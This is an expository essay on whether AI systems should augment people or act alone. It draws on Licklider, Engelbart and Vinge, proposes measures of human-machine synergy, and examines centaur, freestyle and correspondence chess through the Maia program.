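# Building AI systems to augment people or to act alone

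## The two designs and how to compare them

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. The best engines have outplayed every human for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Stockfish, one of the strongest engines today, is far stronger than Deep Blue was, as Ciancarini and Pareschi note in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026).

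A programmer who has such an engine can make two different things with it. One is a player, which takes in a position, searches through possible continuations and returns a move without a person helping to choose it. The other is a tool for exploring positions, which runs the same search but leaves the choice of move to a person. That person might look at the engine's four preferred moves and their scores, try a fifth that looks interesting, follow it eight moves deep, back up, and check what changes if the opponent castles first.

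Whenever a machine has a special ability, such as spotting tumours on a scan or writing code, there is a choice between two designs. In *automation*, the machine does the whole task by itself. *Augmentation* lets a person use the machine's ability while still taking part in the task. If the person and the machine work on the same task in one loop, each responding to what the other has just done, they form a *human-embedded system*.

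A system can depend on a person without having a human in the loop. Nirenburg (2017), in *Cognitive Systems*, gives the example of machine translation. A program like Google Translate finishes its work before a human editor starts correcting it, so Nirenburg classes it with the systems that aim to replace people, even though it still needs the editor. A system designed for translators would instead offer its best version, point out the passages where its confidence was low, present options for those, and adjust over time to how much help a particular translator wanted.

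### Symbiosis, augmentation and prostheses

The case for building the instrument is older than any strong chess program. In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later ran the computing office of the US military's research agency, logged what he did in the hours he regarded as thinking. That log was the starting point for his paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He found that he spent about 85 per cent of the time getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, no two of which defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. He needed several hours to convert the data before he could see the answer, which then took a few seconds.

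Licklider admitted that this sample of one was inadequate, but it explains the division of labour he proposed. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot the graphs. People would also handle the rare situations that no programmer had foreseen, which Licklider thought were too numerous, taken together, to neglect. To make this work, he wanted computers that many users could share, memory that a user could search by name or by pattern, and a desk surface on which person and machine could both draw and write. He also wanted machines that would accept a goal instead of a list of steps.

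Licklider distinguished symbiosis from existing systems that he called "semi-automatic". Their designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, so the remaining operators did whatever could not feasibly be automated. Many present-day systems with a "human in the loop" are closer to this than to symbiosis.

Licklider also conceded more to the other side than people who cite him tend to mention. He thought machines would probably outdo the human brain at most of its functions eventually, so his case for symbiosis, one of the founding arguments for augmentation, applied only to the interim. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do militarily significant thinking on their own by about 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

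Two years later, Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force, described what such work might look like. An architect designs a building at a screen about three feet across. The computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk", does calculations for him but never proposes a building itself. When the architect marks two points on a steep building site, the distance and elevation between them appear. He draws in an excavation, specifies a six-inch floor slab, and moves the whole structure about five feet. When he checks the windows for glare, the clerk computes that one of them will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

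Engelbart put less weight on the machine than the example suggests. He wanted to improve a whole system of a human together with language, artifacts, methods and training, in which changing any one part could change the others. He imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copies any line the writer sweeps it across. Because redrafting takes less effort, the writer can put down thoughts in any order and sort them later, which makes it possible to handle more complicated trains of thought than before. The gain comes from the reorganised way of working, so a designer who supplies the gadget but leaves the method alone will miss most of it. Engelbart recommended building a first prototype to help computer programmers, because better programming would speed up everything after it.

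In the 1990s Kenneth Ford, Clark Glymour and Patrick Hayes gave the idea a new name, the cognitive prosthesis. *From knowledge science to symbiosis science* (Bradshaw, 2013) traces it back to Licklider and compares it to a steam shovel, which is a muscular prosthesis, and to eyeglasses, which are a visual one. A cognitive prosthesis would extend what a person can think, perceive and do with others. Ford therefore proposed to build a combination of person and technology. His lecture abstract, *Toward Cognitive Prostheses* (2009), describes a "systems view" in which human thought and technology are equally important parts of the design and of its evaluation.

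The vocabulary has since become a mess. Ford, Hayes and colleagues (2015) wrote under the title *Cognitive Orthoses*, and Nirenburg uses "prosthesis" for exactly the systems that supplant people, keeping "orthotic" for those that help them. (An artificial leg does replace a leg, and a brace supports one, so the newer usage has something to be said for it.)

Bradshaw's examples come from space. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to run unmanned probes without human involvement, because signals to and from Earth would take too long for anyone to respond to an urgent problem. Few would object to automation there. But the agency's Personal Satellite Assistant, a prototype flying robot the size of a softball, was meant to work beside astronauts and needed constant interaction with them. Bradshaw complained that researchers had taken the probe as the model for everything. A machine that performs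 every task well alone but cannot coordinate with anybody is a liability on a team, and making it more independent does not help it coordinate.

The eyeglasses comparison is helpful up to a point. People judge a pair of glasses only by how well the wearer sees. But a chess engine can also be judged by how well it plays on its own, and it plays better than the person using it.

### Vinge's easier road

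*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is famous for its forecast that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA symposium that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Less famously, Vinge thought that computer networks and better interfaces between people and computers could lead to the same result as the AI project most people pictured. He called this approach intelligence amplification, or IA, a term that Engelbart had already traced to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby.

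He thought IA was very likely a much easier approach, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Building on a working mind ought to be easier than finding out what a mind is and then building a machine that fully matches it.

Vinge suggested several projects that bear on the choice between the two designs. One was to take problems that engineers normally leave to a machine, such as hill-climbing (searching for the best setting of many variables by repeated small improvements), and build displays and controls that let a person steer the search by intuition. Another was to admit teams of humans and computers to chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone in 1993, and Vinge asked how much work had gone into letting a person use that power "to get something even better". He expected such tournaments to do for IA what letting computers compete had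 done for AI. Organisers later held tournaments for these teams, known as centaurs, and the teams' results changed as chess engines grew stronger.

Vinge's third suggestion concerned decision support systems, programs that advise managers and other professionals. He found them too "oracular" and wanted the user to guide the program as well as receive information from it. A program that only gives answers is much closer to the closed player than it looks, because the user can contribute what they know only by accepting or rejecting an answer.

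Nirenburg's account of translation suggests that systems that augment people are harder to build than systems that act alone. In 2017 Google Translate was in daily use, while the collaborative translation system he described did not exist. His explanation was that a partner must understand what people say, what they want and at least some of what they believe, and a closed system can do without this. Language models have since removed much of the difficulty with conversation, but a machine that works with someone still has to do more than its task. Vinge's argument seems strongest for general intelligence, which nobody in 1993 knew how to build. It is weaker for a narrow ability such as chess, because Deep Blue's programmers did not need to find out what a mind is.

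Vinge did not claim much for the safety of his proposal. Researchers who now want to build AI advisers instead of autonomous agents do so largely for safety. Vinge had hoped to conclude that IA was safer, since it at least lets people take part in what happens, but he could not. He thought that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", and that humans have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly. He speculated that a creature built from scratch might be more benign. The worry about the elite does not depend on that speculation, because keeping a person in the loop determines who holds the power but not how that person will use it.

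### Autonomy and opacity

People who object to automation often say that it produces black boxes, systems whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose reasoning nobody can follow or steer. This objection combines two complaints, opacity (nobody can follow the system) and autonomy (nobody can steer it). The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

A mathematical proof from November 2026 is a good example of autonomy with an unusual degree of openness. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. It holds that if such a polynomial has degree d and its value varies by some constant amount, at least one variable must have an influence on the result of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of d. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!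 (By AI, of course)* that this rules out a class of quantum speedups. A quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about mostly random data with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. An earlier attempted proof, which Aaronson blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong.

The proof that worked came from a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running copies of an Anthropic model that was not yet public. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of the run. AI models also wrote the first draft of the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a small, strict program can check every logical step. Two independent implementations of Lean verified the four final theorems. A human reader still had to confirm that the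 statement in Lean matched the conjecture Aaronson and Ambainis had posed, and one of the theorems relied on an outside result that had no Lean version. Experts then studied and understood the proof. UA.News's *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson does not fully understand it himself but considers it correct.

So a machine did nearly all of the task alone, and people could check the result and learn from it. With the chess instrument from the beginning of this section, the player is in charge throughout but can still find the engine opaque. The engine displays a score of +0.7 for a knight move, but Nirenburg quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that the only reason such a program provides for preferring one move to another is that it leads to a part of the search tree where the opponent has worse options.

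A result can also be checked without being understood. Later in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any person to digest. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A certificate also covers only what is in the code. When Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues examined OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, they found that the Lean version did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code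 does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper.

Mathematics is unusual because few other tasks have a checker like Lean. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy to show whether a program was right about a shadow, and nothing can certify that a quiet positional move in chess is correct. When answers can be checked easily and reliably, opacity matters less and a closed system is easier to accept. Otherwise, people have to rely on the machine's reasons, if it gives any, or on its track record.

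### Three yardsticks

*Task performance* is the quality of the result, taking into account the time and money it takes. In chess that means games won, and in radiology it means tumours found and false alarms avoided. A closed system and a human-embedded one compete directly on this measure.

*Support* is the help a person gets during the work. A radiologist gets support if she can question the system, see a usable reason, redirect it, or spend less of the day on drudgery, like the hours Licklider spent plotting graphs. Engelbart also counted better comprehension as a gain, alongside better and faster solutions. Two systems can win the same number of games and differ completely in the support they give. The closed chess player gives none, which is a defect only for people who want to play themselves.

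*Lasting ability* is what the person can do once the machine is gone. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* summarises a relevant distinction, drawn by the mathematical biologist David Krakauer, between "complementary" and "competitive" artifacts. An abacus is complementary because practised users can internalise it and then calculate without one. A competitive artifact improves performance only while the user has it, and may leave the user worse off than before, a loss known as *deskilling*.

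Talk of "amplifying" the mind tends to hide the difference. Edwin Hutchins, whom McCarty quotes in *cognitive prosthetics, expert systems*, studied the navigation of large ships and concluded that tools appear to amplify people's powers only when we look at the product of the work. Someone who writes a shopping list and reads it in the shop has not remembered more than before, but has used writing and reading to get the same result. Buying everything on the list does not show whether their memory improved.

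A system can do well by one yardstick and badly by another, and not always in the way one would expect. An automated system gives no support during the task, but people may learn a lot from its output, as readers of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof did. An assistant can be pleasant and helpful every day for a year without teaching its user anything.

### Three baselines

To judge how well a person and a machine work together, a tester needs three scores on the same cases under the same conditions: the person alone (P), the machine alone (M), and both together (B). The machine-alone score should come from a serious attempt to build a system that acts alone, since a tool designed for a person to use may not produce an answer without one.

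Two different claims can then come out of the test. The *gain over the person alone* is B − P. *Synergy* means that the pair beats whichever of the two is better by itself, so that B is greater than both P and M. (Engelbart quoted a dictionary that asks for more, a total effect greater than the sum of the separate effects, but sums make no sense for something like accuracy, where 70 per cent and 90 per cent would require 160.) If the machine is the stronger of the two, the margin of synergy is B − M, which is the same as

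(B − P) − (M − P)

or, in words, the gain minus the machine's lead over the person. A gain shows synergy only if it is larger than that lead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor reads 70 of 100 scans correctly, a program reads 90 correctly, and the doctor using the program reads 84. A study comparing doctors with and without the program would show a gain of 14 scans, which is a success for a hospital that would never let the program read scans by itself. But the doctor using the program read 6 fewer scans correctly than the program alone. If the doctor tossed a coin for each scan and used the program's answer on heads and their own on tails, they would average 80 correct, which is already 10 of the 14 scans gained.

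Licklider wrote that the partnership would think much more effectively than "man alone", and Engelbart also promised a gain over an unaided human. That was a reasonable standard at the time. The architect's clerk could not have designed a building, so M was close to zero and any gain over the person alone was also synergy. Vinge's question about chess teams already set a harder standard, because by 1993 the machine was a serious player. As M rises, the same gain over the person alone is weaker evidence of synergy, so old evidence in favour of augmentation can go out of date even if nobody made a mistake.

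Researchers have been slow to take up the harder question, even in chess, where all three scores are easy to get. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of chess studies published from 2023 to 2026 and found that seven evaluated synergy between people and AI. None of the 28 groups that involved language models did. Even seven may be an overcount, because the two researchers say their categories do not separate an improvement in human performance from real synergy.

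None of these scores measures lasting ability. To measure that, a tester has to test people alone after they have worked with the machine for a while, and compare them with similar people who worked without it. Timing also affects the ordinary comparison. If a tester measures P only after months of daily use have dulled the person's own skill, P is lower than it used to be and the gain, B − P, is larger, so the machine looks more helpful because it has made the person less skilled.

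## Chess tournaments for people and engines together

In 1998, five years after Vinge proposed letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments, Garry Kasparov tried a version of the idea. He had lost to Deep Blue the year before. He played six games in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, with each player using a chess program of his choice on a PC. Kasparov called this *advanced chess*. ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* quotes an earlier talk in which he explained the appeal, using a game he had played against Viswanathan Anand the day before. He said that with a computer he could have checked all the lines after one pawn move within five minutes, and would have had the confidence to play moves like it.

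The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributed the difference to tactics, or short-range calculation. He was better at it than Topalov, but the program was better than both, so using it narrowed the gap between them. The program also guarded against blunders, which let each player concentrate on strategy, although the clock left them little time to consult the program. No engine played alone at León, so the match could not show whether either player, with an engine's help, played better than the engine would have by itself.

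### The freestyle events

Engines entered by themselves in the *freestyle* tournaments, which began in earnest in 2005 on Playchess, a server belonging to the German company ChessBase. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of them up to 2008, which the magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* ran, hence the name PAL/CSS. Entrants could play as centaurs, using any number of computers, engines, books and friends, or start an engine and leave it to play.

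The grandmasters did well early in the first event, but a team called ZackS won it. Two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer with special-purpose hardware, failed to reach the quarter-finals. Four days before ZackS won, with four entrants left, ChessBase tentatively concluded that the most powerful chess-playing entity in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

ZackS turned out to be Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire. Cramton's US rating was 1685 and Stephen's was 1398. In the Elo system, which calculates ratings from past results, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had his own computers and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2½–1½. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*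 (2005), they used three ordinary computers and four engines: Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger. Some people suspected that a top grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, was secretly helping them, but Kasparov denied it.

The results of the later events were less clear-cut. A team built around Hydra, the machine that had done badly in 2005, won the second event in 2006. Four of the eight finalists that year were engines playing alone. For the third event, the organisers lengthened the games to 60 minutes a side plus 15 seconds a move to give the humans on each team more time. Vasik Rajlich, an international master (the title below grandmaster) and the programmer of the engine Rybka, won that event. Two Czech players won the fourth, and Dagh Nielsen of Denmark won the fifth.

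In June 2007, an engine playing alone won the qualifying tournament of the sixth event. Nickel (2007) reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that Sujay Jagannathan, who entered as "Mission Control", ran Rybka on 32 processors, when a high-end entrant might have had four or eight. Mission Control won five games, drew three and lost none, finishing half a point ahead of a field of 112. None of the grandmasters qualified for the final.

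The winner had exceptional hardware, so the results of the rest of the field are more informative. About half of the entrants let their engines play automatically, and the ten qualifiers were five engine-only players and five centaurs. If people had been adding much, centaurs should have taken more than half of the places. Even five is a generous count, because one of those centaurs, the international master Dennis Breder, had time to take part in only two of his games.

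In the final, however, Mission Control came sixth and Rajlich won, this time with his wife Iweta, a specialist in the French Defence (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, had expected the final to be harder for the machine because all nine opponents knew it was an engine and could prepare for it. When he met Mission Control in the qualifier, he had not known whether he faced an engine or a centaur.

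### Kasparov's claim about process

Kasparov concluded from the first of these events that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. By process he meant how skillfully Cramton and Stephen "coached" their computers to look deeply into positions.

Of the two comparisons, the one with other centaurs rests mainly on ZackS's win. A four-game final is a small sample, because two equal teams that draw half of their games would produce a winner in nearly three out of four such matches. ZackS had also come through a qualifier and several earlier rounds, so luck in the final does not explain the whole run. The win does show that a team did not need a strong chess player. It is less clear that process was the reason, because nobody measured the quality of a team's process except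 by whether the team won. Nobody ran the same four engines on the same three computers without Cramton and Stephen, either.

People working with engines did better than a strong computer alone in 2005, when both Hydras were eliminated early. Two years later, in the sixth event, they did not do better in the qualifier, but they did in the final. Kasparov, writing in 2010, discussed only the 2005 result.

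Even an engine-only entry depended on work people did beforehand. Jagannathan had entered the fifth event under another name, reached the final and finished second from last. He told Nickel that two bugs in the endgame and a series of disconnections had ruined the first day. Before the sixth event he prepared the engine's opening book, the stored list of moves it plays before it starts to calculate. "Alone" here means that nobody helped to choose moves during the game. A person had still chosen the engine, the hardware and the openings, and those choices could help more than anything a person did during play.

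Kasparov's formula should therefore be read as a claim about its time. Centaurs continued to compete with engines for some years. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) describes a tournament with 30 invited entrants, including centaurs and pure engines, and longer games of 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. A centaur was leading on tie-break after 18 of the 29 rounds. But in 2017 an engine won the freestyle Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur finished third.

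### What the person did

Correspondence chess is the best place to look for people's contribution if they needed more time than freestyle gave them. Players used to send their moves by postcard and now enter them on the server of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF). They get 50 days for every ten moves, and a world championship final takes about two years. The rules allow engines, and nobody can win a serious event without one.

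Fischer (2016), in *Better than an engine*, interviewed Leonardo Ljubicic, the 28th world champion. Ljubicic said that the human chooses the opening and steers the engine towards some kinds of position and away from others.

The opening matters because its consequences appear much later, and because the player knows who the opponent is and can prepare. Before his game against Zdenek Straka, Ljubicic studied Straka's past games. He found no weakness in Straka's usual reply when White starts by advancing the king's pawn. Against the queen's pawn, Straka favoured a sharp line that looked vulnerable, so Ljubicic advanced the queen's pawn. He was already aiming for a position 21 moves into the game. He had not analysed it fully, but he liked it because White's pieces were active and Black's were cramped. The game reached that position, and he won.

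Steering is more difficult. Ljubicic's own rating in face-to-face chess was about 2200, while his engines' ratings were above 3300. A team can outplay its engine only if the person can tell where the engine is wrong, and it is not obvious how someone more than a thousand points weaker could do that. Running several engines, as ZackS did, lets the person investigate where their recommendations differ but does not establish which is right. Ljubicic thought that a player of his strength would be bad at judging between several engines, and advised using the same one or two for years to learn which positions they evaluate wrongly. Nielsen drew a similar lesson, "Know Thy Engine!", from one of his freestyle games, which he annotated under the name Alkelele in *Freestyle report + annotated games*.

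A player working with engines can judge how they behave. At move 30 against Straka, Ljubicic's engines ranked a rook move first, but White's score did not improve as they searched deeper. He took this as a sign that the position needed a different approach, so he brought his king into play and later gave up a pawn to make it more active. He then spent many sleepless nights looking for a clear win and could not find one, but the engine's calculation gradually left Black without useful moves.

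### A worked example: Edwards against Lobanov

Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, has described the most striking kind of human contribution, a good move that the engine rejects. *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) annotates a 2017 game he played against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion.

After 11 moves the players had reached a known position in the Sicilian Defence. Edwards, with White, moved a bishop one square, to d3, where it pointed at the pawn next to Black's king. Players and engines had long dismissed the move because of the following line:

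1. Black brings out the queen and attacks. White chases it away with a knight, which has to go to the edge of the board to do so.
2. The queen gives check, and White blocks with a pawn.
3. The players exchange a pair of knights, and a black pawn advances and traps White's other knight at the edge.

Black loses if he captures White's trapped knight, even though White appears to have lost it for nothing. White can sacrifice a bishop by taking the pawn next to Black's king with check. If the king takes the bishop, White's queen gives check, White castles, and a rook swings across to join the attack.

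The sacrifice is White's fifth move in this line, counting the bishop move to d3. That is nine half-moves from the start, and engines routinely search twice as far, so search depth was not really the obstacle. An engine cannot follow every continuation, so it *prunes*, dropping lines that look bad early in order to search the others more deeply. A line that loses a knight looks very bad, and Edwards thinks this is the likely reason his engines kept rejecting the bishop move for days. When he played the line forward to the sacrifice and restarted the engine from there, it confirmed that White was winning, though only after a very deep search.

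Anybody can make the move the engine rejects, go several moves down the line, restart the search and carry the new evaluation back to the beginning. It is hard to know which rejected move to examine this way, since there are dozens in every position. Edwards had written a book about this bishop sacrifice. Lobanov, who often played this variation, saw the danger only after White's pawn had blocked the check. He tried something else and resigned on move 56. Anand, a former world champion at face-to-face chess, reached the same position soon afterwards and chose another move.

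Edwards's win is a good example, but he annotated it himself. He writes that he beat the Russian champion partly because he had "very powerful machines", while sanctions and embargoes have kept Russian players from getting high-performance computers. The idea for the move came from a person, but the game does not show how much of the result was due to people rather than computers.

### Freestyle teams against engines alone

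Single games cannot show how much people added, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared large numbers of performances. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS tournaments and nearly as many by engines playing without people in 2005–2008. A performance is one entrant's play in an event or in a block of games from a long match, and each had to contain at least 100 moves. About half of the engine performances came from computer championships, and the rest came from CEGT, a group that tests engines in long matches against each other.

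Regan had another engine, Stockfish 4, examine every position. He then calculated two kinds of score.

*Move-matching* is the percentage of moves on which the player chose the same move as Stockfish. *Average error* is the average value lost per move, measured in pawns using Stockfish's evaluations. If Stockfish rates its top move +0.50 and the player's move +0.40, the error is 0.10. Regan excluded positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. He also computed a scaled version of the error, because players make larger errors when the game is already lopsided.

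The freestyle entrants were far ahead on move-matching. They produced 8 of the best 10 performances, 42 of the best 50 and 85 of the best 100. If the two sides had been equally strong, they would have produced about half. They fell slightly short of half on average error, whether raw or scaled.

A player can match Stockfish's moves more often than another player and still have a larger average error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over 100 moves a centaur matches Stockfish 65 times and loses 0.10 of a pawn on each of the other 35. Its average error is 0.035 pawns. An engine that matches Stockfish only 60 times but loses 0.05 of a pawn on each of the other 40 has an average error of 0.020 pawns.

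Average error seems the better guide to strength, since choosing the second of two equally good moves doesn't hurt a player's position but lowers their move-matching score. A team might also match more often because it consulted several engines and played the move they agreed on, which another engine is likely to choose too. This is only a guess, but it would explain a large lead in matching without a similar lead in average error.

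Regan recognized that the engine used to judge moves could bias the results. An earlier version of his study used Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so a team could have scored well by playing like the judging engine. Stockfish 4 reduces this problem because it came out in 2013, five years after the last tournament, and only an ancestor called Glaurung existed when the tournaments were played. Both measures still reward play that resembles Stockfish's.

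Some of the remaining biases count against the centaurs. Freestyle fell short because the CEGT engines had such low error, but those engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while most freestyle players had an hour for the whole game plus some seconds per move. The judge was also quick, rarely spending more than 20 seconds on a move. Regan argues that a judge too coarse to catch most errors can still show which of two groups makes more of them. That is reasonable for general quality of play, but less so for the contribution Edwards describes, because a fast engine would probably mark his bishop move as a blunder that loses a knight.

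Regan included the entire set of PAL/CSS tournaments, and about half of the entrants in the sixth event's qualifier were engines playing automatically. "Freestyle" here therefore covers engines playing alone as well as centaurs, so his figures probably understate any difference, good or bad, that people made. The most natural reading is that freestyle entrants as a group played about as well as the best engines of 2005–2008. Any advantage in Regan's figures is too small to hold up under a different measure.

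### Who wins when everyone has an engine

In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) studied which people do well when they play with engines. They identified 112 participants in the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017 who also had ratings in conventional chess, and collected their conventional games. This let them follow the same people across conventional chess, centaur chess, where people played with engines, and engine chess, where the engines played and people only selected and tuned them.

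In conventional chess, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation in the sample) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win a game and 16 percentage points less likely to lose it. In centaur games, the effect of a player's rating on winning disappeared, and its effect on losing shrank to almost nothing. The engine's rating did not predict results either, but everyone could get a strong engine cheaply or free, so this does not show that a weak engine would have done just as well.

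Some people were still better than others at playing with an engine. Krakowski and his colleagues gave each person a second rating based only on earlier results in centaur tournaments. An increase of one standard deviation in this rating raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points, and the rating was unrelated to the person's ordinary chess rating. In tournaments between engines, they found a similar skill in the people who set the engines up, which reduced losses by 8.4 points. This skill was, if anything, lower among better chess players, though that result was statistically weak and came from only 84 games.

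Predicting results from past results is slightly circular, so the three researchers also tested the number of different engines a person had used before as a predictor. People who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. But after an extensive search, Krakowski and colleagues could not find a single explanation of how people add value in engine tournaments, perhaps because competitors keep their settings secret.

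This study supports half of Kasparov's claim much better than the ZackS story does. Over 905 centaur games, being good at working with engines helped, while being good at chess hardly did. The study doesn't test the other half, that a centaur can beat an engine playing alone, because centaurs and engines played in separate tournaments. The skill that separates good centaurs from bad ones might make the good ones better than the engine, or it might consist of knowing when not to overrule it.

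Draws made up 39 per cent of conventional games, 54 per cent of centaur games and 77 per cent of engine games. These shares do not show whether people improved on the engines' play. Centaur games had a winner more often than engine games, but the extra wins could come from human ideas or from human mistakes. The games also come from different periods, as the first centaur tournaments in the data date from 2005 and the first engine tournaments from 2014, by which time engines were considerably stronger and harder to beat.

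### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Almost all correspondence chess games now end in draws. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s by three points. Edwards won the 32nd, played between 2020 and 2022, on tie-break after finishing level with three others, with two wins and 14 draws.

Tartajubow (2025), a chess blogger, notes that 119 of the 136 games in that final were drawn, or 87.5 per cent. Even that rate understates how rarely players won in ordinary play. The crosstable that Edwards printed shows that one competitor lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that this player seems to have forfeited nearly all of them, often from satisfactory positions. One of those losses gave Edwards the first of his two wins. The other win followed an elementary blunder, apparently because his opponent had entered the wrong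 move on the server. The Spectator counted only one ordinary win among the 120 games that did not involve the player who lost 13.

People also sometimes enter the wrong move, a mistake that an engine connected directly to the server would not make. Players at this level get so few chances to win that one such mistake in two years can outweigh everything they gain from their good ideas.

Edwards's best attempt to win was a game against Sergey Osipov that lasted 119 moves. He chose an opening that fixed the pawns in place, because he believes engines are poor at long-term planning in such positions. He planned to force one black pawn forward three squares, one square at a time, and then break through on the other side of the board. At each move he ran his engines for five days or more, on servers that examined nearly 100 million positions a second, and the engines gave more than a dozen moves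 the same score. The pawn advanced the first square on move 71. Edwards thought he could force it to advance the second, but not within 50 moves, and a game is drawn if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. He changed plans, and the game ended in a draw.

Edwards concludes that the engines could neither form his plan nor assess it. But the position may have been a draw whatever White did, in which case a dozen moves were equally good and identical scores were correct. This explanation fits the result at least as well as his.

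Edwards was more pessimistic in a journal article from the same period, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). He placed the win over Lobanov in "the pre-neural net days". Newer engines, such as Leela and recent versions of Stockfish, judge positions with neural networks trained on very large numbers of examples. When Edwards checked his own favourite old games with these engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. He wrote that slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns may be the main hope left to humans, and illustrated this with the game he had failed to win.

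Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that by November 2025 draws made up about 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments. There were too few wins to separate the players, even with the usual tie-breaks. Nickel was helping to organise a 13-player tournament to test a new scoring system, devised by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar, that distinguishes between kinds of draw. If one player has more material at the end of a drawn game, that player gets three points and the opponent gets one, instead of two each.

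Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, told the ICCF in August that 54 per cent of the games in the 34th world championship final had finished after twenty months, "unfortunately all in draws". Some of the remaining games may still produce a winner. They are more likely to do so than the finished games were, because players agree to draws early in dead positions and play on in promising ones. Edwards's game with Osipov, for example, was the last to finish in its tournament.

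All this shows that a better player, a better process or a cleverer opening is now usually not enough for one strong team to beat another. It does not show that people add nothing to their engines, because in the terms of the three baselines, the final gives scores only for B against B, and no entrant plays as M. If chess is a draw with good play, as most experts believe, then two sides that are both good enough will draw even if one is better, and their results will not show the difference.

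The obvious test is to enter an unattended engine, on comparable hardware, in a correspondence event and see whether it loses more games than the human competitors. Edwards calls it a fantasy that someone could hold correspondence masters to a draw by running Stockfish on a laptop, and says of those who believe it, "let them prove it". He attributes the draws to the skill of the players on both sides, who know how to probe their engines' analysis and spend enormous amounts of time doing so. Tartajubow, testing an engine, drew two games against an international master at both correspondence and face-to-face chess. Two games are far too few to refute Edwards, but enough similar results would.

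Edwards still holds his view. On the podcast Back in America, he again described a months-long plan to move a single pawn as an example of what neural networks miss. The example would be more convincing if such plans still won games. An engine can be wrong about a position for days, as it was against Lobanov, and an expert who notices the error improves the analysis. But if the opponent can draw anyway, the result doesn't change.

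Players do not seem discouraged. Entries for the championship's preliminary stage rose by almost 23 per cent in 2026, to 221. People who enjoy investigating positions with a very strong engine get as much out of it as before, and they need a win only to advance to the next round.

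## Chess and Go programs that partner or teach people

The programmers who wrote the engines used in freestyle and correspondence chess wanted them to win games, and left players to work out how to use them. An engine rates a move on the assumption that strong moves will follow, so its top-rated move may be a poor choice for a weaker player who has to find them. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* that people who copy an engine's move into their own games often cannot follow it up.

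A program designed to work with or teach a person would have to take into account what that person is likely to do next. In chess, a program called Maia can predict this, and most of the recent experiments depend on it.

### Maia, a program that plays like a person

Leela, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores the suggestions. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia in 2020. They trained its network instead on tens of millions of games between people, to predict the move the human player made in each position. Maia normally plays without search.

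Maia has several versions, one for each level of skill. Maia 1100 was trained on games between players rated about 1100 on the website Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile. Maia 1900, the strongest version, was trained on games between players at about the 83rd percentile.

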